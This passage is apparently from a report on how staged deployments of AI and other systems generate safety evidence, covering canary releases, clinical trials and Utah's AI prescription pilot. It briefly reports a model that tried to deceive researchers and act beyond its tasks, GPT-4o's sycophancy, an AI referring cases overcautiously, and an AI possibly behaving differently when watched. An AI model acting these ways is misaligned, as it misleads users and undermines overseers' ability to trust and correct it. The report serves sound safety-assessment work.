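Bishop and colleagues also work through an example with a small test fleet. The assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is effectively none over a short test, and wants 90% confidence that the next stage will have no accident. The table gives a multiplier of 3. One car drives for a month without an accident, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 car-months without an accident justify another 39, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

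The rule can't justify the first month, because three times zero is zero. During that month, the assessor has only the initial 80% to rely on. The same problem recurs when a company removes the supervisor. If none of the supervised exposure counts as clean exposure for the system alone, the record starts at zero, and the case for the first unsupervised stage needs other evidence.

Expanding a fleet also uses up the covered exposure faster. In another example, five vehicles work in a restricted site for two years with a multiplier of 5. That record would cover the same five vehicles for ten more years. If the company instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the covered period shrinks to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps it at 15 months or more. The vehicles are the same in every plan, so a slower rollout only gives the company more time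 to notice a problem.

A single accident invalidates the calculation. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a strong warning. But this limitation makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet of road cars later in the fleet's life, because even an acceptably safe car will eventually crash. The method also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same from one stage to the next, although developers typically improve the product between stages.

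### Reusing a record after a change

An updated system has a short record of its own and a long one from its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so the old record can't simply carry over. But discarding it seems wasteful if the change was small.

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by adding a second belief, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no new miles from it. An assessor who is 99% confident needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed.

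This counterintuitive result arises because the assessment of the old version began with 90% confidence that it met the design goal, while the assessment of the new version has no such starting confidence and relies entirely on the comparison. If the comparison is doubtful, the worst case is that the old version is superb and the new one is unacceptable, and a longer record for the old version doesn't rule that out. At 80% confidence, a very long record for the old version even increases the number of miles the new version needs, because it makes it more probable that the old version is superb.

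Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, keep the car the same and change its setting, from autumn and winter to spring and summer in one city. They find that 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in the old season can replace about 120 in the new one. The assessor needs these beliefs beforehand:

- 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000
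- 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, for which the paper points to a drop in adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%

The claim, that there is no more than one failure in 1,000 scenarios, is weaker than the belief behind it. The benefit of adding scenarios from the old season also levels off. With 200 clean scenarios in the new season, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence from 84% to 90%, and the beliefs limit how much further it can rise.

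If those beliefs are wrong, the result is no longer a safe lower limit. In the figures from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who claims 99% confidence that an update is harmless will ask for 19 million new miles and report 95% confidence at the end. If the evidence about the update supported only 80% confidence, the assessor should report only 78% after those miles.

Moving from winter to summer is also a favourable example, because most people would expect summer driving to be easier. A company removing a supervisor would have to believe that the system alone is no more dangerous than the system with someone ready to stop it, which is disputed for most systems. In Zhao and colleagues' version of the method, an assessor who gives that belief at most a 10% chance and has 90% confidence in the supervised system gets a guaranteed confidence of zero in the unsupervised one, however long the supervised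 record is.

### Failures that a supervised count leaves out

All these methods assume that the counted failures are the ones that matter. For a supervised system they usually aren't, because the count includes only harms that the supervisor failed to prevent.

Suppose a car makes one hazardous error every 100,000 miles, and its safety driver catches 99% of these errors. The car would crash 10 times per million miles on its own, but only 0.1 times under supervision. The first million supervised miles will probably be free of crashes, in which case the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 crashes per million miles, less than a third of the unsupervised rate. After 100 million supervised miles and ten crashes, the bound falls to about 0.17 per million, roughly 60 times lower than the unsupervised rate. More supervised miles reduce the uncertainty about the supervised crash rate, but they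 don't change the gap between that rate and the unsupervised one.

The first million miles also contain about ten interventions. A stretch with an intervention is not failure-free, so a company that enters it as zero failures is using the wrong formula. It should enter the corrected count of harms from the harm-rate equation.

In the earlier million-mile example, that count was five crashes. With five failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 10.5, so the 95% upper bound is 10.5 crashes per million miles. The bound allows for chance in the sample, but not for mistakes in the engineers' judgements about the interventions.

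Those judgements can matter more than any plausible amount of extra driving. In the calculation by Zhao and colleagues, one death raised the required distance from 186 million miles to 3.88 billion. If a safety driver swerves around a cyclist, reviewers may disagree about whether the car would have killed her, and their decision changes the required distance by a factor of more than 20.

The log has to contain enough detail for such verdicts. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad show that even if an assessor makes pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail, the resulting claim can still be dangerously optimistic. A developer who wants to use these methods therefore has to decide what each log entry will record before the stage starts,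 because driving more miles later won't recover details missing from earlier entries.

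## Canary releases: small exposure without a supervisor

In a canary release, the new version answers real users' requests without a supervisor, and engineers count what goes wrong. The resulting record needs no correction for harms that a supervisor caused or prevented. Because some users will get bad answers, the company gives the new version to only a small number of them.

### The procedure

Google illustrates the method with a simple web service that supplies data such as product prices. The new version, the canary, gets 5% of the traffic, and the old version serves the rest as the control. Engineers compare a few metrics across the two versions, such as the share of requests that end in an error, to decide whether to widen the release or roll it back.

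If a new version has a defect that makes 20% of its requests fail, releasing it everywhere would make 20% of all requests fail until someone fixed it. With a canary that receives 5% of requests, the defect makes only 1% of all requests fail. That also makes the defect harder to notice, because an engineer looking at the whole service may mistake a 1% error rate for ordinary noise. An engineer who compares the two versions separately would see a 20% error rate for the new one and almost no errors for the old one.

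The control has to be comparable to the canary. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, with the same size and the same type and amount of traffic. It advises against using the machines already in production as the control. Those machines have been running for a while and have cached often-used data, so a newly started copy may be slower whichever version it runs.

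Some teams have no control at all. They replace the old version everywhere and compare the figures before and after. Google considers this risky because time itself is one of the biggest causes of change in the metrics. If a release goes out on Monday and errors rise, the new version may be at fault, or people may simply use the service differently on working days. A control running in parallel gets the same Monday. (A robotaxi company that compares this quarter's cars with last quarter's is making a before-and-after comparison too, with weather and roadworks in place of weekends.)

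### Size, duration, time of day and metrics

A canary has to be larger or run longer when requests are more varied. The release schedule limits how long it can run, since a team that ships 20 changes a day can't watch each one for a week. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. Spinnaker's guide suggests starting with three one-hour runs, each with at least 50 data points per metric.

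For long jobs such as video encoding, the canary must last at least as long as one job. Likewise, if an AI agent typically spends two days on a task, a three-hour canary won't contain a single task from start to finish.

The canary should also include a busy period, and its metrics must cover only the time it was running. If engineers judge a 30-minute canary by errors over the past hour, half of that hour came before the canary began, so it may fail because of an earlier outage.

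For the price service, Google would watch error codes and response times, but not processor use, which can rise without users noticing. A dozen metrics is about the maximum. In a small first stage, Google prefers unmistakable signals such as crashes. A larger second stage can then give more confidence in the result.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the tool Google built to judge canaries automatically, and reports that good health metrics are surprisingly rare. Adding weak metrics makes the results worse. It can also hide a failure in a strong one. In Spinnaker, if one metric in a large group fails and the rest pass, the group still passes. A developer who averages a measure of harmful outputs with 20 measures of speed could promote a fast but dangerous version. Spinnaker lets engineers mark a metric as critical, so that its failure alone fails the canary.

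### A test of "worse", with no opinion on "safe"

Google's canary tool checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Its designers wanted it to answer one question, "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" Davidovič and Beyer state that it doesn't try to establish absolute health. It returns a pass or fail, and one failed check fails the canary.

Comparing a new version with the old one is sensible for a company that already has a working service, because the old version has proved acceptable in use and engineers don't have to define "healthy" separately for thousands of programs. But a new version that does as much harm as the old one will pass. Small increases in harm can also accumulate across releases. If a check allows a 5% rise in errors, 20 releases in a row can each add 5% and pass, together multiplying the error rate by about 2.7. Google therefore recommends checking absolute targets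 as well.

Relative comparison works worst for serious harms, the events that matter most in a safety case, because their count is usually zero. Davidovič and Beyer concede that their tool behaves extremely poorly when a metric is normally zero. If the control has no harms and the canary has one, the percentage increase is infinite, but the difference may still be due to chance.

People can undermine the test, too. The tool learns what is normal from past releases, so if an engineer keeps retrying a release that failed for a good reason, the tool eventually stops flagging the problem. Engineers have also ignored a failed canary and pushed out a broken release.

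Passing a canary release therefore supports only the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one on the chosen metrics. This gives an assessor some of the confidence needed to reuse the old version's record after an update. The safety of the old version needs its own evidence, and a system with no predecessor has nothing to compare with.

### What 100,000 requests can reveal

Suppose a canary handles 100,000 requests. A fault that strikes one request in 10,000 will appear about ten times, and the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A fault that strikes one request in 1,000,000 appears 0.1 times on average, so the canary misses it about 90% of the time. If those 100,000 requests were 1% of a day's traffic, the rarer fault will strike about ten times a day after full release. (By the rule of three, a clean canary of this size gives an upper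 bound of about 1 in 33,000.)

Engineers can also miss a fault that does appear in the canary. If the old version fails on one request in 1,000, a canary of 100,000 requests should produce about 100 errors without any new fault. A fault that adds ten errors brings the total to 110, but chance alone produces at least that many about one time in six. Even with a very large control group, the canary would need about a million requests for the extra errors to put the total three standard deviations above the expected count.

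The same ten failures would be obvious if they were of a kind the old version never produces, such as a new crash message. Choosing a metric that isolates the fault the designer is worried about often helps more than doubling the size of the canary.

### What the method gets right

A canary release is very useful for judging how a system behaves alone because nobody corrects its individual outputs. One error can lead to another, as it would after full release. Engineers do intervene, but they do so by withdrawing the whole version, after its outputs have taken effect and the outcome has been logged.

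One exception is that the old version can, in effect, act as a supervisor. Google points out that two requests from the same user may go to different versions. Suppose an app automatically repeats any failed request. If the canary fails and the second attempt reaches the old version, the user gets an answer and notices nothing. After full release, the second attempt might fail too. The canary can also contaminate the old version's results by damaging data that both versions use, which raises both error rates.

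Some products also have supervision built in. An agent that asks its user for approval before running each command is supervised no matter how the company released it.

### What the method needs

A canary release can catch a problem only if the signal arrives before the release ends. A crash shows up within seconds, but a person who follows bad financial advice may lose the money a year later, after the canary has ended and been judged a success, and never tell the company that gave the advice.

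The harm also has to be reversible, or at least small. Google's calculation of 20% times 5% is about availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. When 1% of requests fail for ten minutes, most users try again and forget about it, but rolling back a release that leaked 1% of customers' files doesn't make those files private again.

One way to protect users from a new version's mistakes is to send it a copy of each real request and discard its answers. The requests are realistic, but because the answers are discarded, the test can't show how the version's errors would build on each other. The method is also awkward for agents, because an agent that receives a copied instruction to pay an invoice will pay it a second time unless engineers block the payment.

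Some faults should stop a developer from starting even a canary release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal testing and to act beyond its assigned tasks. Giving such a model to 1% of users would expose fewer people, but it would not reduce the risk to each of them.

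Finally, the canary's traffic has to resemble the rest of the traffic. Employees and volunteers are convenient first users, but they tend to be more skilled and more forgiving than the public.

### No stage: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent customers an update to its rules for detecting attacks, then withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack.

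CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, although the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

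CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. It did not stage its detection rules, which are meant to counter new attacks quickly. For those, it relied on a stress test from March, the success of four earlier rules of the same type, and an automatic checker that wrongly assumed there would be 21 values. None of the four earlier releases had exercised the case that later failed.

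Almost any canary release would have caught this, probably even one of a hundred machines, because an affected machine crashed the next time Windows sent the software the relevant kind of event.

The outage also shows that a rollback may restore little. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, but the number of Windows machines reporting in was back to about 99% of its earlier level only by 29 July. The company has since added canary tests for these rules, after which it releases them to increasingly large groups of customers, with a waiting period after each group.

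### The wrong metric: GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI ran a small test before its update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

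In the earlier test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it launched the model because the user data were good.

A larger canary release would have produced the same wrong result with more confidence, because people often like being agreed with. A canary metric is also more informative if the developer hasn't trained on it, but this update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, so the test scored the model partly on what it had just been trained to increase. OpenAI believes that adding this data helped weaken the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

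OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems on the strength of qualitative doubts, even when the user tests look good.

### Faults that look like noise: Claude, 2025 and 2026

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the postmortem, in which Anthropic blamed three separate infrastructure faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. One bug affected some requests to two models from 26 August to 5 September, according to an incident notice quoted in Willison (2025). On 12 September, Anthropic reported on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put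 mitigations in place.

The metric was again the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the complaints at first looked like normal variation. Crash counts and error codes can stay normal while quality falls, because the server still returns an answer, even if it is a poor one.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

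- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much less waiting on most tasks. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
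- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. This hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic had tested all this internally, but many employees ran a different build from the one customers had, and two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce. The bug also needed an idle session, so a canary of less than an hour with only new sessions could not have triggered it. Anthropic now promises waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable, which suggests that the public stage had been missing or too brief.

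The changes also overlapped. Each affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Google's advice to run one canary at a time should prevent this confusion. The April instruction went out alongside a new model.

The metric was also too narrow for that last change. Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing, and only a broader set of evaluations showed a drop of 3%. A loss of that size is hard to see in live use. If an agent completes 70% of its tasks and a new version completes 67%, engineers need about 3,800 tasks from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With no supervisor checking the work, they also have to infer which tasks succeeded from signs such as how often users undo the agent's edits.

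## Clinical trials: what the phases show and what close monitoring hides

Drug developers also start with a few people and then add more, but they can't rely on a rollback the way Google does. A drug's harms may take months to appear, and withdrawing the drug doesn't repair a damaged kidney. So developers also supervise patients closely. Trial staff choose the patients, test their blood on a schedule and change the dose when a result looks bad. Most of this stops once the drug is on sale.

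### The four phases

The typical sizes in this table come from the FDA's guide to clinical research.

| Phase | Main question | Typical size | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Too many serious side effects at one dose |
| 2 | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? | Up to several hundred | Too few patients improve, or too many are harmed |
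| 3 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with a placebo or an existing treatment? | 300 to 3,000 | An independent board sees clear benefit, clear harm or no prospect of an answer |
| 4 | What happens in general use? | Several thousand, plus ordinary patients | Nothing planned; the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug |

The early stopping rules are crude. Many phase 1 cancer trials use a rule called 3+3, in which three patients get a dose and the next group gets a higher one if none of the three has a serious side effect. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has a serious side effect. A dose that causes serious side effects in 30% of patients still passes about half the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² × 0.7³ = 0.49).

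A phase 2 trial might treat ten patients and stop if fewer than two improve. That rule stops 74% of trials of a drug that helps one patient in ten, and 15% of trials of a drug that helps three in ten.

In phase 3, the board has to account for checking the data repeatedly. If it tested the results five times at the usual 5% level, a useless drug would have about a 14% chance of looking different from the placebo at least once. Boards therefore require much stronger evidence to stop early. Anyone who checks a deployment stage every week and promotes the system at the first good result runs the same risk of mistaking chance for a real effect.

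### Why rare harms appear after approval

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If 500 of those patients take the drug and it seriously harms one person in 5,000, there is a 90% chance that the trial will produce no cases. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 500 people rules out only rates above about 1 in 170. If a million people then take the drug, it will seriously harm about 200 of them. A harm that takes two years to develop won't appear in a six-month trial of any size.

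In a 2017 JAMA study, Downing, Shah and colleagues found that 32% of the 222 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 had a safety event after approval, over a median follow-up of 11.7 years (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Drugs with accelerated approval, which can rest on earlier and less direct signs of benefit, had higher rates of safety events.

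A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 69% had a safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first one. That share is much higher than Downing and colleagues' figure, but it includes ordinary label warnings, which they didn't count. Without those warnings, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had an event, although these drugs have been on sale for less time than the ones Downing and colleagues studied.

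These figures suggest that approval leaves many safety questions open, though not that the overall judgement after phase 3 is usually wrong, since only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn. The FDA evidently knows that questions remain. Of the 110 drugs and biologics it approved from 2009 to 2012, 88% came with at least one required follow-up study, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

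Follow-up after approval also has limits. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviews 24 such studies. In those that measured effectiveness, the results were never judged significantly different from phase 3. But none of the studies had a comparison group, so their counts of side effects couldn't show whether patients would have fared better on something else.

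### Spironolactone: the trial, Ontario and Scotland

Spironolactone is an old diuretic that makes the body retain potassium. Too much potassium in the blood, called hyperkalaemia, can stop the heart. The risk is higher in people with weak kidneys and in those who also take ACE inhibitors, a standard group of heart drugs.

The Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study (RALES), published in 1999, tested spironolactone in severe heart failure. In addition to their usual treatment, 822 patients took the drug and 841 took a placebo. Nearly all of them were also taking an ACE inhibitor as part of that usual treatment. Over an average of two years, 35% of the spironolactone group died, compared with 46% of the placebo group, and the trial stopped early because the benefit was clear. Serious hyperkalaemia occurred in 14 patients on the drug (2%) and ten on placebo (1%), a difference that chance could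 easily explain.

The investigators took precautions to keep that number low. They excluded anyone whose blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was above about 221 µmol/L, and anyone whose potassium was already above 5.0 mmol/L. They tested the patients' blood every four weeks for the first 12 weeks, every three months for the rest of the first year and every six months after that. When potassium rose, they could reduce the dose or stop the drug. The 2% rate was therefore measured under supervision, with blood tests as the monitoring and dose changes as the interventions.

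Doctors then began prescribing the drug widely. Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues followed older patients in Ontario in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study* (2004). These are their figures for patients who took ACE inhibitors and had recently been in hospital for heart failure:

| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
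| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with those admissions | 0.3 | 2.0 |

They estimate that Ontario had 560 more of these admissions and 73 more deaths in 2001 than expected from the earlier trend. American Medical News (2004) reports that the trial's 30% reduction in mortality did not appear in the province's figures.

Admissions rose about as fast as prescriptions, so the data don't show that the drug became riskier for each patient after 1999. The risk in ordinary care may already have been well above the risk in the trial, but with few patients exposed to it. Other treatments also changed over those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate their effects from those of spironolactone. But the jump followed soon after publication, and there is a plausible mechanism. HCPLive (2006) describes a study of ordinary care in which only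 two thirds of patients on spironolactone had their potassium and creatinine tested, whereas every patient in RALES was tested.

Wei, Struthers and colleagues (2010), in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity*, followed everyone in the Tayside region of Scotland who collected a prescription for the drug between 1994 and 2007. Prescribing increased sharply after RALES, as it had in Ontario, but hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia did not, and hyperkalaemia among outpatients became less common. The researchers attribute this to careful monitoring in ordinary care, which they could examine because they had linked prescriptions and admissions to laboratory results. The Ontario team had prescription claims and admissions but no laboratory results, so it couldn't check whether missed tests had caused the rise in admissions there.

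The Scottish results don't show that the drug is safe for everyone. Wei and colleagues report that 76% of the heart failure patients who developed hyperkalaemia had previously had a creatinine reading above 220 µmol/L, almost exactly the RALES cutoff for excluding patients.

The RALES result was correct, but it applied to selected patients who had regular blood tests, and doctors in Ontario seem to have adopted the drug without always meeting those conditions. Tayside's experience suggests that a system can go into wide use safely if the supervision continues.

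### Testing what happens without the doctor

When a company wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter, the FDA has to decide whether people can use it safely without a doctor. It doesn't settle this from the prescription record alone. The company typically tests whether people understand the label, and then runs two further kinds of study:

- In a self-selection study, people read the package and decide whether the drug is right for them. Researchers compare each decision with the person's medical history.
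- In an actual-use trial, people buy the drug in a shop-like setting, take it home and use it as they see fit. Researchers record who took it, how, and for how long.

Merck sought to sell lovastatin, a cholesterol drug that doctors had prescribed since 1987, over the counter. In its six-month actual-use trial, CUSTOM, about 3,300 people considered the product and about 1,060 took it. Only about 10% of the users met all the label's conditions on age, cholesterol level and other risks of heart disease. Many of the users' mistakes were probably harmless, and Merck argued that most users came close to meeting the conditions. In January 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 against over-the-counter sale, and the FDA refused it. Years of prescriptions couldn't show how well people would choose for themselves, because doctors had been making that choice.

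The FDA approved Opill, a progestin-only contraceptive pill, for sale without a prescription in July 2023, after its advisory committee voted 17 to 0 in favour. The manufacturer, HRA Pharma, had run an actual-use trial called ACCESS, in which 883 people used the pill for up to 24 weeks and reported taking it on more than 90% of days. In a separate self-selection study of about 200 women with a history of breast cancer, who shouldn't take the pill, nearly all correctly decided against it.

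However, the ACCESS data had a serious fault. About 30% of participants reported taking more tablets than they had received, so FDA reviewers doubted the adherence figures. With no doctor present, the trial depended on participants' diaries, and keeping a daily diary may itself remind people to take a pill. The committee could accept this partly because the drug had a long safety record and an unintended pregnancy also carries risks. A developer planning an unsupervised stage should expect the same measurement problem and keep records that don't depend on users' memories.

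These trials remove the supervisor for everyone. A developer could also remove supervision for a randomly chosen group, keep it for the rest, and compare the two groups directly.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah, an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity and pharmacy records, asks about symptoms and other drugs, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases:

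1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The phases move from approving every action to reviewing actions afterwards, and then to reviewing only a sample. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. In a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, run by the company Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000.

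Legion's first gate allows four disagreements in 250. With exactly four, the 95% upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 3.6%. The second gate allows nine in 1,000, which gives a bound of about 1.6%. These samples can reveal a system that often makes poor decisions, but not one that seriously harms one patient in 5,000.

Doctronic's original sample was also small for its scope, because 250 patients across 192 drugs averages little more than one per drug. The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, although the list's cardiovascular class alone has about 40 drugs.

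Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

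The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because only the disagreements got a second review, which could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If each physician would wrongly accept an unsuitable renewal 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of two physicians judging independently would accept it is 51%. The 91% figure is closer to an intervention count, since it means physicians questioned about 90 of every 1,000 renewals the AI would have issued by itself. Many of those renewals were probably fine, but as with a safety driver's interventions, the count alone doesn't show how many of the physicians' questions prevented harm.

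The reviewers also judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that pharmacy records don't reliably include recent laboratory values, new diagnoses or hospital notes. If a patient's kidneys are failing and the patient doesn't know, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal and count as agreeing.

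Spironolactone is on Doctronic's signed list, and so are several ACE inhibitors. The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, which is hard to square with the events in Ontario. The AI is supposed to ask whether patients have had the appropriate tests, and the memorandum proposes stricter checks for some drugs, including a blood test for another diuretic, chlorthalidone. The two drugs that the state reports removing are butalbital and flecainide. (Lovastatin is on the list too, but there a doctor has already chosen the patient, so the problem that sank its over-the-counter sale mostly doesn't arise.)

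About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A physician had authorised every prescription up to then, so this is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. When Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician reviewed every refill in phase 1. That is a sound control argument for phase 1, but it doesn't support phase 2.

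Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". How much this matters depends on the volume. If the system issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten of them are dangerous, a 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, which the reviewer would still have to recognise as dangerous.

ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that in July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every refill and the company expected to move to automated refills soon. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the state would decide whether to continue it. The published results therefore describe supervised operation and can't yet show whether patients do as well without the review. They also can't show whether patients do better than with ordinary renewals, because the pilot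 has no control group and its users chose to take part. The state acknowledges this unknown self-selection in its memorandum.

### Google's AMIE in a clinic

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history and suggests diagnoses. In a study published in 2026, 100 patients of a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston chatted with it before an appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it under safety rules set in advance, but never had to.

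The physician stopped none of the 100 conversations, which gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of conversations this physician would stop. This doesn't bound the rate of harm, because a wrong suggestion that broke none of the rules would not have led to a stop, and every patient saw a doctor afterwards.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases. Blinded reviewers rated its diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about the same as the doctors', but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors could read AMIE's summary before seeing the patient, so the charts weren't fully independent of the AI.

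This study is close to a phase 1 drug trial. It shows that a clinic can run such conversations under live monitoring without frequent trouble, which is a reasonable basis for a larger supervised study. It was not designed to justify removing the physician, and it was too small to do so, with one clinic and no control group.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Clinical trials and staged AI deployment are most alike in how participants are selected and how closely they are monitored. For both drugs and chatbots, results from selected, closely monitored people may not apply to others. Over-the-counter trials are also a good model for AI developers because they test unsupervised use directly, without relying on results from supervised use.

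The comparison with clinical trials fails when the product changes between phases. A spironolactone tablet contains the same molecule in phase 3 as in phase 1, so evidence from each phase adds to the last. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Its co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. That could help patients, but it would change the threshold the physicians had been checking. If the company tunes the AI after phase 1, the 250 prescriptions reviewed in each group are evidence about an earlier version. The state says it isn't rushing to make the AI less cautious.

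One remedy is for the developer to freeze the version during a stage and repeat part of the stage after a significant change. For AI medical devices, the FDA can also approve a plan in advance that specifies which changes the manufacturer may make and how it will test them.

A faulty AI update can give thousands of patients the same wrong answer on the same day, whereas one patient's bad reaction to a drug usually has no effect on the next patient. But engineers can withdraw the update within hours and rerun the logged cases on the corrected version, while researchers cannot repeat a patient's first dose of a drug.

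The last difference is that an AI system, unlike a molecule, might react to being observed. Patients and doctors can react too, which is why many trials hide from both who is getting the drug. The AI might behave differently if something in a request reveals that a physician will check its answer. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the AI's inputs identical in the reviewed and unreviewed phases, so that renewal requests don't indicate whether anyone will check the answer before it reaches the pharmacy.

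## Using interventions as evidence: disengagement counts and replay

A safety driver's takeovers, like the physicians' objections in Utah's pilot, don't show by themselves how much harm they prevented. An assessor can count them or try to reconstruct what would have happened without each one.

### What a disengagement report contains

From 2014 until new rules replaced the requirement in 2026, California made companies report their disengagements, the moments when automated driving ended during a test trip. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required each annual report to give, for every disengagement, the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, who or what ended automated driving, and the cause in plain language. Companies also had to report how many miles each car drove each month.

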